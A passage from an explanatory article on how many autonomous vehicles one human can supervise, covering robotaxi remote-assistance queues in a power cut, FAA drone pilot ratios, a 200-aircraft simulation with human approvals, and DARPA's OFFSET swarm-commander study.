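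The company said its confirmation rule dated from its early deployment, when it had fewer cars, and had worked in smaller power cuts. Having cars ask an operator for confirmation creates little work for operators when the fleet is small, but a single event can trigger many requests at once in a large fleet. A company therefore needs to retest its rules as its fleet grows.

As a different safeguard, Zoox says it monitors how busy its operators are in real time and, if necessary, takes robotaxis out of service, brings in more staff or transfers work to another centre. This keeps the queue from getting long. It works less well in a sudden emergency, because cars already on the road still have to get past the dark traffic signals to reach a parking space.

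Missy Cummings, who led some of the earlier experiments with simulated aircraft, thinks the power cut shows that governments need to regulate remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Markey reached a similar view and asked federal safety officials to investigate the companies, as Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. Requiring companies to publish the number of requests and the slowest 1% of response times would answer more of the open questions than fixing a ratio of cars to operators, because seventy operators who are plenty on an ordinary Saturday might be far too few an hour later if requests surge.

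### One pilot, one drone

American law sets a much lower default ratio for drones. Under Part 107, the Federal Aviation Administration's rules for small drones, a pilot may fly only one aircraft at a time unless the agency grants a waiver. Large delivery companies fly under separate approvals. In August 2025 the FAA proposed rules for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight that would rely more on automation and less on a pilot at the controls.

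Drone light shows are the most visible exception to the rule. With a waiver, one pilot can launch hundreds of drones on preprogrammed paths. The pilot does not diagnose each drone's problems, and can deal with many of them by ending the show or letting the drone land itself. A parcel delivery company can't rely on the same ratio, because its drones fly over unfamiliar streets and an operator may have to work out why one has stopped. The number of drones a waiver permits can also be larger or smaller than the number one person could help in time.

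Developers also claim large team sizes in simulation. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes software that coordinates simulated teams of 200 aircraft under human supervision. Grosvenor and colleagues work for the company that built the software, and they present their results in fluid dynamics and space operations as stronger evidence than the aircraft simulations. In their design, the software checks each important action against fixed limits, while a person sets the goals, approves important actions and can override the system.

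Those approvals could limit how many aircraft one person can supervise. If each of 200 aircraft needed one approval an hour and each approval took 18 seconds, approvals alone would fill the supervisor's hour, leaving no time to handle failures. Software that can coordinate 200 aircraft therefore does not ensure that one person has enough time to judge what they do.

### Commanding a swarm as a group

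The best-known field test of one person supervising a very large team of robots was part of OFFSET, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA. *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes how a single "swarm commander" sent more than 100 drones and ground robots on missions such as searching buildings at military training sites built to resemble towns. The commander chose a tactic and where to use it, and the software assigned it to suitable vehicles.

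During the final exercise, the researchers estimated the commander's workload from body-worn sensors and other measurements. Their algorithm estimated five components (cognitive, visual, auditory, speech and physical) and combined them into an overall score. This method avoids interrupting the commander with questions, but the score is still an estimate, and the threshold for overload is partly a matter of judgement.

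The estimated workload frequently crossed that threshold, but according to Adams, only for a few minutes at a time, and the commander still completed the missions, often in difficult weather. The commander belonged to the team that developed the system, so the result shows what an expert can do with familiar tools and is weaker evidence about a newly trained operator on an ordinary shift.

An operator who commands groups can supervise more vehicles than the usual fan-out estimate, because the operator's time no longer grows with each vehicle. If the operator spends 30 seconds giving a group its task and the group then works alone for ten minutes, simple fan-out gives 21 groups. That is 21 vehicles if each group has one vehicle and 420 if each has 20, for the same amount of operator work. The number of vehicles then depends mostly on how well the software divides up the task.

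This saving disappears when a single vehicle needs individual help. If one drone out of 100 drifts off course without reporting a fault, someone has to find it. An operator who spent 3 seconds checking each drone in turn, and had a 50% chance of noticing the problem each time they checked the faulty one, would take an average of seven and a half minutes to find it. An operator who was also choosing tactics for the other 99 would take longer, and might not look at all while overloaded.

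A completed mission is little evidence that the commander noticed such failures quickly, because a swarm can often succeed after losing several members. Another drone can search the building instead. But if one of a robotaxi company's 100 cars stops on a railway crossing, the other 99 cannot make up for it by arriving on time.
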